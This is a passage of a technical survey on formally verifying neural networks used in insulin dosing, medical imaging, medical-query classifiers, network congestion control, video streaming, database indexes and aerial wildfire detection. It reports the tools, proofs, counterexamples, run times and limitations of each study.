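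Monotonicity alone does not make a prediction safe for dosing. The forecast of no change is monotonic even though it ignores insulin. A network that underestimates insulin's effect can also be monotonic, and could cause an overdose. Suppose one unit lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL but the network predicts a fall of only 10. A controller aiming for a fall of 50 would give five units, enough to lower glucose by 250. Setting weights to zero could make a network underestimate the effect, and the constrained network did react less strongly to insulin than the other two. The same two-copy query could check a further property, that the prediction falls by at least a certain amount per unit.

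Later work on glucose prediction used equally small networks. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) uses a network with two layers of eight neurons, partly because larger networks are harder to verify. The training data came from 30 simulated patients. The formal checks serve as evidence in a written safety argument.

No insulin pump maker is known to have reported a proof of this kind for a product on sale. Medtronic's 670G, the commercial system that Dutta and colleagues described in 2018, used a PID controller, which calculates the dose from the current glucose error, its accumulation over time and its rate of change. Such a controller has no neural network to verify.

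## Diagnostic networks: images, text and regulatory filings

A diagnostic network only assigns labels, such as marking which parts of an X-ray show the lungs, whereas a dosing controller acts on the patient. No equation defines what a lung looks like, so researchers usually check local robustness to small changes in the input. The 2019 review *Model-Based and Data-Driven Strategies in Medical Image Computing* described formal verification as much harder for neural networks than for traditional models. It noted that researchers mostly attacked medical networks to find failures rather than trying to prove there were none.

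### Medical images in NNV3

In September 2026, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, presented a new version of a verification tool from Vanderbilt University and listed medical imaging among its new benchmarks. The tool computes the set of outputs that a network can produce from a set of inputs. It describes both as star sets, which contain every

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ with Pα ≤ q.

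Here c is the original image, each v is a pattern that can be added to it, and the linear constraints Pα ≤ q limit the amounts. If every pixel can change independently, each one needs its own pattern, so a 256 × 256 greyscale X-ray needs 65,536. Linear layers transform c and the patterns exactly. For the ReLUs there are three options:

- Exact analysis splits the set in two at every undecided ReLU. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) introduced this for image networks. If robustness fails, the method can return a whole set of counterexamples.
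- Over-approximate analysis keeps a single, slightly enlarged set, which makes it incomplete.
- Probabilistic analysis runs the network on random samples and computes a set that contains most of the outputs. The result is not a proof.

Tumlin and colleagues use the probabilistic mode for medical images because exact analysis is not feasible for networks that label every pixel. They name lung X-rays as an application but do not test a medical network. Their closest tests used other images and ran on a computer with a 24-core Intel i9 processor, 64 GB of memory and an Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU.

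| Mode | Network | Change per pixel | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-approximate | Classifier of four-frame videos of digits | up to 1/255, 2/255 or 3/255 | 7 of 10 proved, 3 unknown at each size | 35–38 s on average |
| Probabilistic | Reduced YOLO object detector | up to 1/255 | 3 of 3 hold with high probability | 111–132 s |

The kind of set used in the video test can also represent a three-dimensional scan, with slices in place of frames. But a CT scan can have hundreds of slices, and each one adds to the memory and time required.

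The detector test is weak evidence that medicine needs the probabilistic mode. Tumlin and colleagues offer this mode for networks too large for sound analysis, but alpha-beta-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 queries on the same detector in this year's VNN-COMP.

### Probabilistic guarantees for segmentation

In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) describe a probabilistic method for segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. They tested it on lung images, retinal scans from the OCTA-500 dataset and street scenes.

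Separate guarantees for each pixel would be useless. If each of 65,536 pixels keeps its label with a probability of 99.99%, the possible failures add up to 6.6 expected errors per image, so nothing follows about the image as a whole. The method instead looks for one set that contains the entire output:

1. Run the network on random images from the input region and enclose the outputs in a convex shape.
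2. Add a final step to the network that moves any output outside this shape back onto it.
3. On new random images, measure how far this step moves the outputs.
4. Enlarge the shape by a margin that covers nearly all of these distances.

An earlier method from the same group used a small ReLU network in place of the second step and bounded its outputs with NNV. It ran out of time or memory when the perturbations covered the whole image.

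The number of samples in the third step determines the strength of the guarantee. Suppose the margin covers the largest of m distances. The chance that all m samples miss the worst 0.1% of inputs is 0.999^m, which falls below 0.1% once m reaches 6,905. For the detector, Tumlin and colleagues used 9,230 samples, the number required if the second-largest distance sets the margin. This gives at least 99.9% confidence that at least 99.9% of images drawn in the same way produce an output inside the set.

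However, an attacker chooses images deliberately, and the failures may lie in a small part of the region that random samples almost never reach, as with the worst cases in power grids. The guarantee is better suited to ordinary noise, if the simulated noise resembles the scanner's.

The method also classifies pixels differently from a complete verifier. Hashemi and colleagues call a pixel "non-robust" only if every permitted perturbation changes its label. If only some do, they call it "unknown", whereas a complete verifier would report a counterexample. "Unknown" therefore covers both real failures and pixels for which the computed set was too loose to decide.

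The main score is the percentage of robust pixels. A score of 99% on a 256 × 256 image leaves about 655 pixels without a guarantee. All of them could lie along the edge of a lung, where an error matters most. A robust pixel may also have had the wrong label from the start. No influence on a clinical system is reported.

### Recognising medical questions

Exact results exist for text. The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP has two classifiers, one for medical queries to a chatbot and one for questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. Neither makes a diagnosis. The proposers suggest using such classifiers to screen a user's message before a larger language model answers it.

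A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, turns the sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The classifier receives 30 numbers and has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and two outputs. To create a query, the proposers generate variants of a sentence with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing. They then find the smallest box, or hyper-rectangle, that contains the embeddings of these variants. The property holds if the classifier gives every point in the box the correct label.

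The benchmark has 1,080 queries with a limit of 20 seconds each, for a total of six hours, the maximum the competition allows. According to Ladner and colleagues, alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all of them in 2026, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. Both ran on a cloud server with an Nvidia A10G GPU. PyRAT solved 1,047. The verifier nnenum uses a complete algorithm, but its implementation can still contain mistakes, and it received 54 penalties for wrong verdicts or missing counterexamples.

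These totals combine the two classifiers. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) reports Marabou's results for medical queries alone, on an earlier set of 989 boxes. The sentence-rewriting program Polyjuice generated the variants for those boxes.

| Training | Test accuracy | Boxes proved |
|---|---|---|
| With the rewritten sentences as extra data | 93.2% | 38.2% |
| With attacks inside the boxes | 93.5% | 82.2% |

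The two networks are almost equally accurate, but Marabou proved more than twice as many boxes safe for the second. For a network with ordinary training, Marabou's result fell between the two, at 61.6%. On that network ERAN, a tool that combines bound propagation with a MILP solver, proved only 50.1% of the boxes safe. At least 11% of the boxes were therefore safe, but ERAN as configured could not prove it.

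Marabou never proved more than 46% of the boxes for the robot questions, so most of the competition's 662 counterexamples probably come from the classifier for those questions. The verdicts helped the researchers compare training methods, but no influence on any chatbot in use has been reported.

### Why a proof can miss a rephrasing

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and two rephrasings of a question lie at (0.1, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.2). The smallest box around them runs from 0.1 to 0.3 in the first dimension and from 0.2 to 0.4 in the second. A third rephrasing at (0.35, 0.3) falls outside the box, so the proof does not cover it.

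With 30 numbers this happens much more often, because a new sentence has to fall inside the range on every one of them. If the numbers are independent and all the sentences come from the same distribution, the chance of this for a box around n sentences is

((n − 1)/(n + 1))³⁰.

This share is 0.004% for six sentences and 55% for a hundred, and reaching 90% takes about 570. Real embeddings are not independent in this way, and a new sentence may also land in a box drawn around a different question, so the true share can be higher.

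Casadio and colleagues tested the fitted boxes on 11,209 new variants of the medical sentences, and 28.7% fell inside one. Proving every box would therefore give no guarantee for the other 71%. Cubes that extended 0.05 in each direction around the original sentences contained almost as many variants (28.5%), but cubes a tenth as wide contained only 10. The fitted boxes were easier to verify than the larger cubes. For the network with ordinary training, Marabou proved 61.6% of the boxes and 38.0% of the larger cubes.

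Most points in a box are also not the embedding of any sentence, so a counterexample may never occur in practice, as with the colonoscopy images. A box can even contain a sentence with a different meaning. One language model, asked to rephrase a question about whether the user was talking to a human, produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If Sentence-BERT places this sentence in the box, a proof that the classifier gives every point in the box the original question's label guarantees that it mislabels this sentence.

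### What a verifier would add to an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues outlined one for an artificial pancreas in *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*. One part of their argument shows that the dosing algorithm is safe if the glucose predictions are accurate, and the other shows that the predictions are good enough.

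Their evidence for the second part comes from tests and from a verifier. The average error in the tests was 3.03 mg/dL, against a limit of 12. The verifier checks physiological requirements, for example that glucose does not change faster than is physically possible in the body, that it rises after a meal and that insulin lowers it.

The predictor takes an hour of glucose, insulin and meal data (36 numbers) and predicts the next half hour. When the researchers let every input vary over its full range in the data, the network violated every requirement. They then narrowed the ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error until some of the requirements held. They used nnenum and, where it failed, Marabou. The table compares the original network, which has 16 hidden units, with a larger one that has 192.

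| Property | Past glucose, mg/dL | 16 units | 192 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose changes by at most 20 in five minutes | 130–180 | proved | proved |
| Same | 109–180 | proved | proved after 16 days |
| Above 200 half an hour after a meal | exactly 180 | proved | proved |
| Same | 180–183 | counterexample | proved |
| Below 220 half an hour after insulin | 212–222 | proved | counterexample |

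The checks ran on a 3.6 GHz Intel Core i7 processor with 16 GB of memory. Bagheri and colleagues report that one proof took 16 days and describe the other times only as fast enough. The 16-day query's glucose range is only 42% wider than that of the query above it, but because the range applies to each of twelve glucose readings, the input region is about 67 times as large.

The third row fixes all 36 inputs. This is not really verification, because running the network once would give the same answer. Allowing the glucose readings to vary by just 3 mg/dL produced a counterexample for the smaller network.

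Choosing ranges until a property holds is acceptable if the assurance case states the ranges and the device stays within them. An artificial pancreas cannot stay within a range such as 130–180 mg/dL, because it has to work when glucose is dangerously low or high. The test error is also weak evidence about those situations, since 99.75% of the simulated data lay in the normal range.

Some of the original violations may also result from flaws in the formulas. One requirement is that insulin takes time to work. Its formula is satisfied only if, after a large enough dose, the first five predictions lie at or outside the limits of 70 and 180 mg/dL and the sixth lies within them. A correct prediction for someone whose glucose stays normal would violate it. The same formula also represents a different requirement, about when insulin in the blood peaks.

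The assurance case has a place for an argument that the formulas express the clinical requirements correctly. Bagheri and colleagues consider this point settled because every requirement they could test has a formula. But a verifier only checks the formula it is given, so someone who understands diabetes would have to review whether each formula matches its requirement.

### Regulators and approval files

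Makers of medical devices already have a way to submit such evidence. Bagheri and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its 2014 guidance on infusion pumps, suggested including an assurance case in the application for approval. A proof about a neural network could support one of the claims in an assurance case.

Existing artificial pancreas systems may not need a neural network verifier. Bagheri and colleagues list four commercial systems approved in the United States or Europe. One of them, Tandem's Control-IQ, predicts glucose with a simple linear regression. An engineer can check that more insulin never raises such a prediction just by looking at the signs of the insulin coefficients.

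Formal proof also seems to be uncommon for ordinary medical software. Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) write in *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (software as a medical device) that most manufacturers rely on testing. Several of the co-authors work for a company that specialises in formal verification, so they have an interest in presenting testing as inadequate. But their examples support the claim, since all five successes they describe involve conventional software in rail, aviation, shipping, nuclear power and space. At the Darlington nuclear station in Canada, for instance, a regulator accepted mathematical proof as part of the evidence for the shutdown software.

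Malhotra and colleagues propose that manufacturers add proofs to their existing development process and list any unproved properties as remaining risks when they release a device. They do not discuss how to do this for neural networks.

Neither they nor Bagheri and colleagues name a medical device whose approval file cites a proof about a neural network. The influence on approvals is therefore recorded as "none reported", but much of an application is confidential, and a public summary can omit the methods behind a manufacturer's safety claims.

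## Computer networks and databases: congestion control, video streaming and learned indexes

Some neural networks make routine decisions inside computer systems, such as how fast to send data or which computing job to start next. Like the cruise controllers, they suit exact verification, because most of them are small and take a few measurements with a clear meaning. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, list 13 such networks, nearly all with between 20 and about 1,500 neurons. They checked three of them, all products of reinforcement learning:

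- Aurora sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the internet. If it sends too fast, the network delays or loses packets, and if it sends too slowly, capacity goes to waste.
- Pensieve picks the quality of each four-second chunk of a streamed video. A high-quality chunk on a slow connection can make playback stop.
- DeepRM decides which waiting job in a computing cluster gets processors and memory next, or whether to start none for now.

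Their tool, whiRL, turns a property into queries for Marabou, so the researchers first had to adapt the networks. They replaced Aurora's curved activation function with ReLUs and retrained the network to about the same reward. Pensieve and DeepRM produce probabilities, so they trained versions that always take the highest-scoring option. The verification results apply only to the modified networks.

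### Properties and verdicts

Aurora receives the ten most recent sets of three measurements. The latency gradient shows whether delays are growing. The latency ratio is the current delay divided by the smallest so far, and the sending ratio is the number of packets sent divided by the number that arrive. A positive output raises the sending rate, a negative one lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged.

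Conditions count as excellent if all ten sets have a gradient within 0.01 of zero, a latency ratio of at most 1.01 and a sending ratio of exactly 1. They count as poor if the delays are just as short but every sending ratio is at least 2, so at least half the packets are lost. This can happen on a link with so little buffer space that it drops packets instead of queueing them.

In the table, k is the number of consecutive decisions in the query. The queries ran on a single thread of a 2.5 GHz Intel Xeon E5-2670 v2 machine with 16 GB of memory. For one decision, Aurora has 48 neurons, Pensieve 384 and DeepRM 20.

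| Controller | Property | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Excellent conditions: the rate does not stay the same forever | no counterexample up to k = 10 | seconds |
| Aurora | Excellent conditions: the rate eventually rises | counterexample at k = 2 | seconds |
| Aurora | Poor conditions: the next decision lowers the rate | counterexample at k = 1 | seconds |
| Aurora | Poor conditions: the rate eventually falls | no counterexample up to k = 8, then timeout | seconds to hours |
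| Pensieve | Fast connection: quality eventually rises above the lowest level | counterexample at every k from 2 to 8 | seconds to about an hour |
| Pensieve | Slow connection: quality eventually falls to the lowest level | no counterexample for k from 2 to 8 | seconds to about an hour |
| DeepRM | Half the resources free, five small jobs waiting: start one | proved | seconds |
| DeepRM | All resources free, one large job waiting: start it | counterexample | seconds |
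| DeepRM | No resources free, five small or five large jobs waiting: start none | counterexample for both sizes | seconds |

The paper's comment on the DeepRM proof describes the large-job property instead of the small-job one in the table, but a later proof, discussed below, supports the table.

The first Aurora property is very weak because it excludes only an output of exactly zero forever. A controller that kept lowering the rate would satisfy it. The Pensieve counterexamples are more informative. They are videos of 12 to 36 seconds in which every chunk after the first has the lowest quality, although each chunk downloads in less time than it takes to play. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that training penalised interruptions so heavily that the network learned to be too cautious.

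The researchers also tried the properties as an acceptance test during training. Aurora trained for seven episodes, and the properties that held at the end already held after the first. The others never held, so more training of the same kind would probably not have helped. The researchers suggest changing the rewards or adding rules that override the network, but report doing neither. The recorded influence is "none reported".

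### Chaining copies of Aurora

A property such as "the rate eventually rises" concerns a series of decisions. To express it as one query, whiRL places k copies of the network side by side and links their inputs. Aurora's inputs form a sliding window, so if m₁, m₂, … are successive sets of measurements,

- copy 1 receives m₁ to m₁₀,
- copy 2 receives m₂ to m₁₁,
- copy k receives m_k to m_(k+9).

The query therefore has 3(k + 9) inputs and 48k ReLUs. For k = 5, it has 42 inputs and 240 ReLUs, whereas five unconnected copies would have 150 inputs.

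whiRL searches for endless failures by looking for a cycle, which is a series of bad decisions that leads back to the window where it started. In a two-step cycle, the measurements must alternate between two values. The counterexample for excellent conditions has this form, with Aurora repeatedly lowering the rate until it reaches the minimum and then staying there.

The query allows any network measurements within the permitted ranges, regardless of Aurora's sending rate. This makes proofs stronger, but a counterexample may be a sequence that no real connection would produce. Here the measurements are plausible, because a sender that slows down on an uncongested link will usually still have short delays and no packet loss.

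The solving times for "poor conditions eventually lower the rate" show how the work grows with k.

| Decisions (k) | ReLUs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 48–144 | seconds |
| 4–6 | 192–288 | minutes |
| 7–8 | 336–384 | hours |
| 9–10 | 432–480 | timeout at 24 hours |

The wheeled robot's full-circle queries also had 384 ReLUs and took hours. Even if the verification in the last row had finished, it would not have ruled out a cycle of 11 decisions or an endless series of bad decisions that never repeats exactly. Marabou is complete for each query, but a search up to a fixed k cannot prove a property of runs of unlimited length.

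### Proofs for runs of any length

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) added such proofs in whiRL 2.0 using k-induction, which drops the requirement that the series return to its start. For poor conditions, the verifier now checks whether any starting window allows k consecutive decisions in which Aurora never lowers the rate.

If a single query finds no series of five decisions in which Aurora fails to lower the rate under poor conditions, it also rules out every longer series, because a longer one would contain a series of five. Aurora is then guaranteed to lower the rate at least once in every five decisions for as long as conditions stay poor.

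If the query does find a series, the property may still hold. The series might start from a state that the system never reaches, or it might always end in a good decision one step later. The tool then increases k and repeats the query, alternating with ordinary searches for a violation that begins at a permitted state. For Aurora, every window is a permitted start, because a congestion controller has to recover from any situation.

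Marabou proved the property for poor conditions at k = 5 in about 4.5 hours on a computer with six Intel i5-8500 cores at 3 GHz and 32 GB of memory. The earlier search had timed out at k = 9 without settling whether the property held.

For excellent conditions, whiRL 2.0 proved within seconds, at k = 2, that the rate eventually rises. This contradicts the 2021 counterexample, which also had k = 2. If Aurora can repeat a cycle of two rate decreases, the new query should have found it. Amir and colleagues state that they used the earlier formulation and describe the property as one that the first tool could not verify, but they do not mention the counterexample. Different weights would explain the conflict, since the ReLU version of Aurora is a retrained network and each training run produces different weights. A different latency limit would also explain it, and the later paper gives that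 limit only as a symbol. Until someone reruns both queries on the same file, neither result should count as a fact about Aurora in general.

The proof would also be weaker than it seems, because "eventually rises" means only that Aurora keeps raising the rate from time to time, but can also lower it in between. If Aurora alternated between raising the rate by 1% and cutting it by 10%, the property would hold, but after ten such pairs the rate would be 61% lower.

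### Finding the limits of good behaviour

A verifier can help with this by measuring how bad a single decision can be. The two "invariants" that whiRL 2.0 found for Aurora are bounds on one decision. They are simpler than an invariant in the usual sense, which is a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside, like the safe states in the cruise control proof.

The first search finds the largest rate cut that Aurora can make in excellent conditions. The user fixes the input ranges, and the tool uses Marabou to check whether the output can fall below some value. If it can, the tool tries a lower value, and if it can't, a higher one, until the answer is precise enough. The second search finds how high the past sending ratios must be to guarantee that Aurora lowers the rate. Each search took a few seconds.

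Eliyahu and colleagues admit that constants in the original properties, such as the 1% limit on latency, are somewhat arbitrary. A search also addresses this weakness by replacing a guessed threshold with a measured one.

Amir and colleagues then trained several versions of Aurora on the same data until each earned about the same reward as the original, and searched all of them for cases where they failed to lower the rate. Some failed only when the highest sending ratio in the window was at least twice the lowest. Others failed whenever the ratios exceeded a fixed level, even if they were steady. A developer who expected long periods of heavy loss would want to avoid the second group, but the rewards did not show the difference. The wheeled-robot researchers used verification results to choose a policy, but this paper reports no such choice.

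### What was proved about Pensieve and DeepRM

whiRL 2.0 explained the earlier verdicts on DeepRM. Marabou proved in seconds that if the queue holds five identical jobs, the network always scores the second job above waiting, however much of the cluster is in use. DeepRM therefore does start a small job when half the resources are free, but it also never waits when the cluster is full. The proof shows that the network gets every case of this latter kind wrong, whereas testing could only have suggested this and the 2021 counterexamples could have been rare inputs.

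According to the paper's appendix, the new proof for Pensieve shows only that it does not pick the highest of six quality levels on a slow connection. The paper describes this more broadly, as a proof that Pensieve lowers the quality, and reports that it took about 20 minutes. The proof consists of 111 separate cases, one for each download time from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1. In each case, all eight past chunks have the same download time, and little besides the number of remaining chunks can vary. The proof does not cover a connection that took 5 seconds for one chunk and 12 for the next. No influence is reported for any of the three systems.

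### Comparing two nearly identical situations

Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) object in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* that earlier checks covered only isolated situations chosen by an expert. This is a little unfair to the Aurora properties, which cover ranges, though tiny ones. Their tool, diffRL, lets every input vary over much of its normal range. Like the study of insulin predictions, it compares two copies of the network, and the second copy receives slightly different inputs. One measurement moves in one direction by up to 0.01 in the monotonicity check, while all of them may change by that much in the robustness check.

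When a network chooses from a list, the tool splits the property into one query for each forbidden pair of choices. For example, suppose a small rise in measured throughput must never make Pensieve lower the video quality by three or more levels. With six levels, there are six forbidden pairs, such as a drop from the highest level to the lowest. The property holds exactly when none of the six queries has a solution.

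The researchers ran Gurobi, Marabou and alpha-beta-CROWN on a 2.4 GHz Intel Xeon Silver 4314, with a limit of 600 seconds per query. The Aurora in this study had nine inputs and layers of 128 units. Under the three properties, Aurora should not switch from clearly raising the rate to clearly lowering it when more packets arrive or when delays shrink, and it should not switch in either direction when all inputs change slightly.

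| Share of each input's range | Gurobi | Marabou | alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | all three proved | all three proved | all three proved |
| 100% | counterexample to all three | timeout | timeout |

With nine inputs, 70% of each range covers only about 4% of the input space's volume (0.7⁹). For Pensieve, the researchers cut the same amount off both ends of a range. If they did the same here, the proofs leave out the shortest delays and the heaviest losses, where the earlier Aurora properties apply. The paper mentions no GPU, so the timeouts may understate what alpha-beta-CROWN can do.

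In the Aurora counterexamples, the output changes substantially, from at least 0.25 to at most −0.25. Aurora samples its decision from a normal distribution centred on the output, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The chance that the first sample raises the rate and the second lowers it is therefore at least Φ(0.5)², or 48%, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The paper gives a figure of about 40%.

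CMARS divides a mobile network's radio capacity among groups of users. In a lightly loaded network, one version assigned 3 blocks of capacity to a group, but 29 after each input changed by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. This version has two layers of 32 ReLUs, and Gurobi settled every query about it within the time limit.

Pensieve was also easier to verify with smaller layers. Versions with 64 and 128 units per layer earned nearly identical rewards in training, but the smaller one had about 45% fewer undecided queries. For the larger version, about 60% of the settled queries were settled by only one of the two tools that could read the network. A developer who wants proofs would therefore benefit from training the smaller version and running more than one verifier. Zangooei and colleagues propose retraining on the counterexamples but have not done so, so the influence remains "none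 reported".

### Learned indexes and the NN4Sys benchmark

NN4Sys, a benchmark in VNN-COMP, extends this work to databases. The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed it with researchers at Northeastern University. Ladner and colleagues list eleven networks in the 2026 version, with 33,000 to 37 million parameters and 1 to 308 inputs. Two are learned indexes, four estimate how many rows a database query will return, and five choose video quality.

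An index finds the position of a key, such as a customer number, in a sorted table. A learned index predicts the position and then searches the entries around it. If the prediction is never off by more than 100 places, the search covers 201 entries. Repeated halving finds the right one in at most 8 steps, compared with 20 for a whole table of a million rows. The property to verify is therefore an error bound, which requires that the predicted position for every key in a given interval fall within a matching interval of positions.

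For the keys already in the table, the database can also get this bound without a complete verifier, by running the network once on each key and recording the largest error. A verifier adds a guarantee for keys between the stored ones. Neither guarantee lasts if the table changes. For example, inserting 500 rows at the top moves every later record by 500 places, so a bound of 100 no longer holds.

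The row estimates help a database decide the order in which to carry out the parts of a query. The natural property to verify is monotonicity, since a search for customers aged 30 to 50 cannot return fewer rows than one for ages 30 to 40. The video networks also have monotonicity properties, and both groups have error bounds. Monotonicity compares two runs of the same network, which the competition's file format could not describe until this year, so a benchmark had to build two copies of the network into one file.

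The proposers also changed the networks to suit the verifiers. The original learned index is a tree in which a first network chooses which of several others makes the prediction. Verifiers handle this choice badly or not at all, so the proposers trained one larger network to replace the tree, and the proofs cover only that replacement. Some of the benchmark's networks contain sigmoids, so, as with ml4acopf, some verdicts come from tools that are not complete for the networks they check.

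Neither the 2026 report nor the report for 2025 by Kaulen and colleagues describes any effect on a database or a streaming service. The benchmark's proposers call it an early step towards giving system developers confidence in neural networks.

### Properties taken from older algorithms

In these systems, it is often unclear which decisions are wrong. Nobody can label every combination of network speed and buffered video with the correct quality. In *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out that even NN4Sys's creators acknowledge that their properties are subjective. The paper proposes deriving properties from hand-written algorithms that engineers have tested for years and that the neural networks are meant to replace.

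Suppose that on a slow connection with little buffered video, one older algorithm picks 300 kilobits per second and another picks 750. The derived property allows either rate and forbids Pensieve's four higher ones. If the older algorithms together use every rate in a given situation, there is no rate left to forbid, so the method derives no property for it.

The tool, SpecTRA, groups similar situations from recorded decisions into boxes, each defined by a range for every input. Each box must contain a minimum share of the useful records, and all the boxes together must cover a minimum share. A box may allow only a limited number of outputs. Within these limits, SpecTRA tries to keep the total volume of the boxes small, because a large box's rule also applies to situations that nobody recorded.

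Chaudhary and colleagues report that the derived properties exposed previously unknown weaknesses in leading networks for video streaming and congestion control. But a network that outperforms the older algorithms must sometimes make different decisions from them, so a counterexample is not always a mistake. The researchers accept this and describe the properties as guidance rather than strict requirements. A complete verifier can prove that a network follows the boxes' rules, but a person still has to judge whether the network should follow them.

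### Using certificates during training

Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, criticize existing methods for verifying congestion controllers because a counterexample shows a developer that the network is wrong but not whether the latest change made it better. Their system, also known as Canopy, uses formal certificates to guide training.

A certificate based on bounds has the advantage that it can improve gradually. Suppose Aurora's output should be positive throughout some region, and bound propagation shows that it is at least −0.8. After a change to the weights, the bound rises to −0.3. A complete verifier might return a counterexample both times, but training can reward the increase in the bound. Such certificates are incomplete, and as with the power-grid networks trained on worst-case bounds, part of the improvement may come only from the network becoming easier to bound.

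A developer can combine the two approaches by training with bounds and then running a complete verifier on the finished network.

### Why a simple rule may be enough

No network or database operator appears to have reported running a model that passed a complete verifier. According to Chaudhary and colleagues, many people still doubt that neural networks are practical in computer systems, because services such as video streaming need reliable performance in changing conditions.

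Where operators do use such a network, a few lines of code can often enforce the same property, as with the surgical robots and the vancomycin doses. Eliyahu and colleagues note that some of the systems they studied already include checks that override the network. For Aurora, a rule could raise the rate by 1% whenever all ten sets of measurements are excellent and the network's output is zero or negative. This guarantees an increase at the next decision, which is stronger than guaranteeing that the rate eventually increases. A cluster scheduler can check whether a job fits before starting it. If a learned index looks in the wrong place, the database can fall back on an ordinary search, which takes longer but still returns the correct result. A poor row estimate also makes a query slow but does not change its result.

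Rules are less convenient for properties that compare two situations, because a running controller receives only one of them as input. An engineer could limit how much capacity CMARS may add or remove at once, which would prevent the jump from 3 blocks to 29, but this would also slow its response to a real surge in demand. For monotonicity, Zangooei and colleagues suggest restricting the neural network's structure, which is how the insulin researchers obtained their guarantee.

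A verifier can still show which rules are necessary. The DeepRM proof shows that the scheduler needs a check for a full cluster. The search on Aurora found a range of losses in which the network always slows down, so the controller needs a rule for heavy loss only outside that range. Eliyahu and colleagues add that whiRL could include the override rules in the query, so that a proof would cover the controller as it actually runs.

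## Wildfire detection: verifying a network from an operational product

Most of the networks in the earlier sections came from researchers, who could shrink or retrain them to suit a verifier. The veriFIRE project, run by the defence company Elbit Systems and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, started from an industrial system for detecting wildfires from the air. An infrared sensor on an aircraft takes images of the ground. Neural networks check these images for fires but do not steer the aircraft.

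The team published its first verification results in June 2026. In one place it describes the system as under consideration for use, and in another the networks as deployed. It also says real industrial models are often larger than the ones it studied, so the verified detector may not be the version used in operation.

Elbit sells a wildfire product called FireShield. Elbit Systems' *Bringing Order to Wildfire Chaos with “FireShield”* describes sending an aircraft with a thermal camera to confirm a fire that other sensors have reported. The veriFIRE researchers do not name FireShield, and their detector may not be part of it.

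### Why fire strength and blur

*veriFIRE* (2022), the paper that set out the project's plan, explains that clients had little interest in ordinary local robustness. A client wants to know whether the detector will still recognise a fire that grows, which a proof about small independent pixel changes does not settle. The 2026 work checks two properties:

- Intensity: as the fire's signal grows from 1 to 2 times its original strength, the detector's confidence must not fall.
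- Blur: the confidence must stay at or above a fixed threshold τ for every plausible way in which the sensor blurs the fire.

The detector takes a 25 × 25 pixel crop with two channels and returns a single confidence score. It has three convolutional layers, one hidden dense layer and 92,481 parameters.

For the first property, let b be a recorded background and t the pattern that a fire adds to it. The detector then receives

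b + s·t, with 1 ≤ s ≤ 2.

For example, a pixel with a background value of 40 and a fire signal of 30 rises from 70 to 100. Only s varies, so adding one linear layer, as in the fog model for cars, reduces the verifier's inputs from 1,250 to one.

A query with one copy of the detector can compare the confidence at each strength only with a fixed number, most naturally the confidence at s = 1. Confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7 at strengths of 1, 1.5 and 2 would pass, despite the fall from 0.9 to 0.7. To rule out every fall, a query has to compare two strengths, which takes two copies of the network, as in the study of insulin predictions.

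### A second network that imitates the sensor

The sensor spreads a fire's signal over neighbouring pixels. Its manufacturer supplied a formula for the resulting patch of 5 × 5 pixels,

I·ψ(x, y, σ),

where I is the fire's intensity, x and y are its offsets from the centre, and σ is the width of the blur. The offsets run from −0.5 to 0.5, presumably in pixels. The ranges of σ and I are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much blur counts as plausible.

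The team considers this formula hard for current verifiers because it contains nonlinear operations they do not normally support. The team therefore trained a second network to imitate the formula by turning the four numbers into 25 pixel values. This network has 18,521 parameters and three hidden layers of 64, 128 and 64 units. A fixed layer inserts the pixel values into the middle of the second channel and leaves the rest of the background unchanged. The verifier treats the imitation, the insertion and the detector as one network with four inputs.

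Fixing the background also removes most of the work in the first layer. Each unit in that layer depends on only 3 × 3 pixels, so changing the patch can change at most 3,136 of the layer's 33,856 outputs.

### Verdicts and times

The researchers used alpha-beta-CROWN, which is complete for ReLU networks, on a computing cluster. They do not name the processor or GPU models.

| | Intensity | Blur |
|---|---|---|
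| Varied inputs | 1 | 4 |
| Proved | 1,134 (56.4%) | 548 (27.3%) |
| Counterexample found | 877 (43.6%) | 212 (10.5%) |
| Timeout | 0 | 1,251 (62.2%) |
| Mean time for a proof | 237 s | 8,014 s |
| Mean time for a counterexample | 212 s | 44 s |
| Resources per query | one CPU, 64 GB of memory | one GPU, 64 GB of memory, limit of 4 hours |

The 2,011 intensity queries averaged 226 seconds each, and none took more than five minutes. The reported average for blur, 2,188 seconds, includes every timeout as zero. If each timeout is counted as the four hours it used, the average is about 11,100 seconds, or just over three hours. At that rate, one GPU would need about 260 days to run the whole set of blur queries.

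The number of blur queries is uncertain. The description of the experiment gives 1,698 backgrounds, while the results give 2,011 queries. The counts for the three verdicts add up to 2,011, so that figure is probably right.

For blur queries, finding a counterexample took less than a minute on average, while completing a proof took more than two hours. Most of the undecided queries would therefore probably end in proofs with more time, but some may have a rare counterexample.

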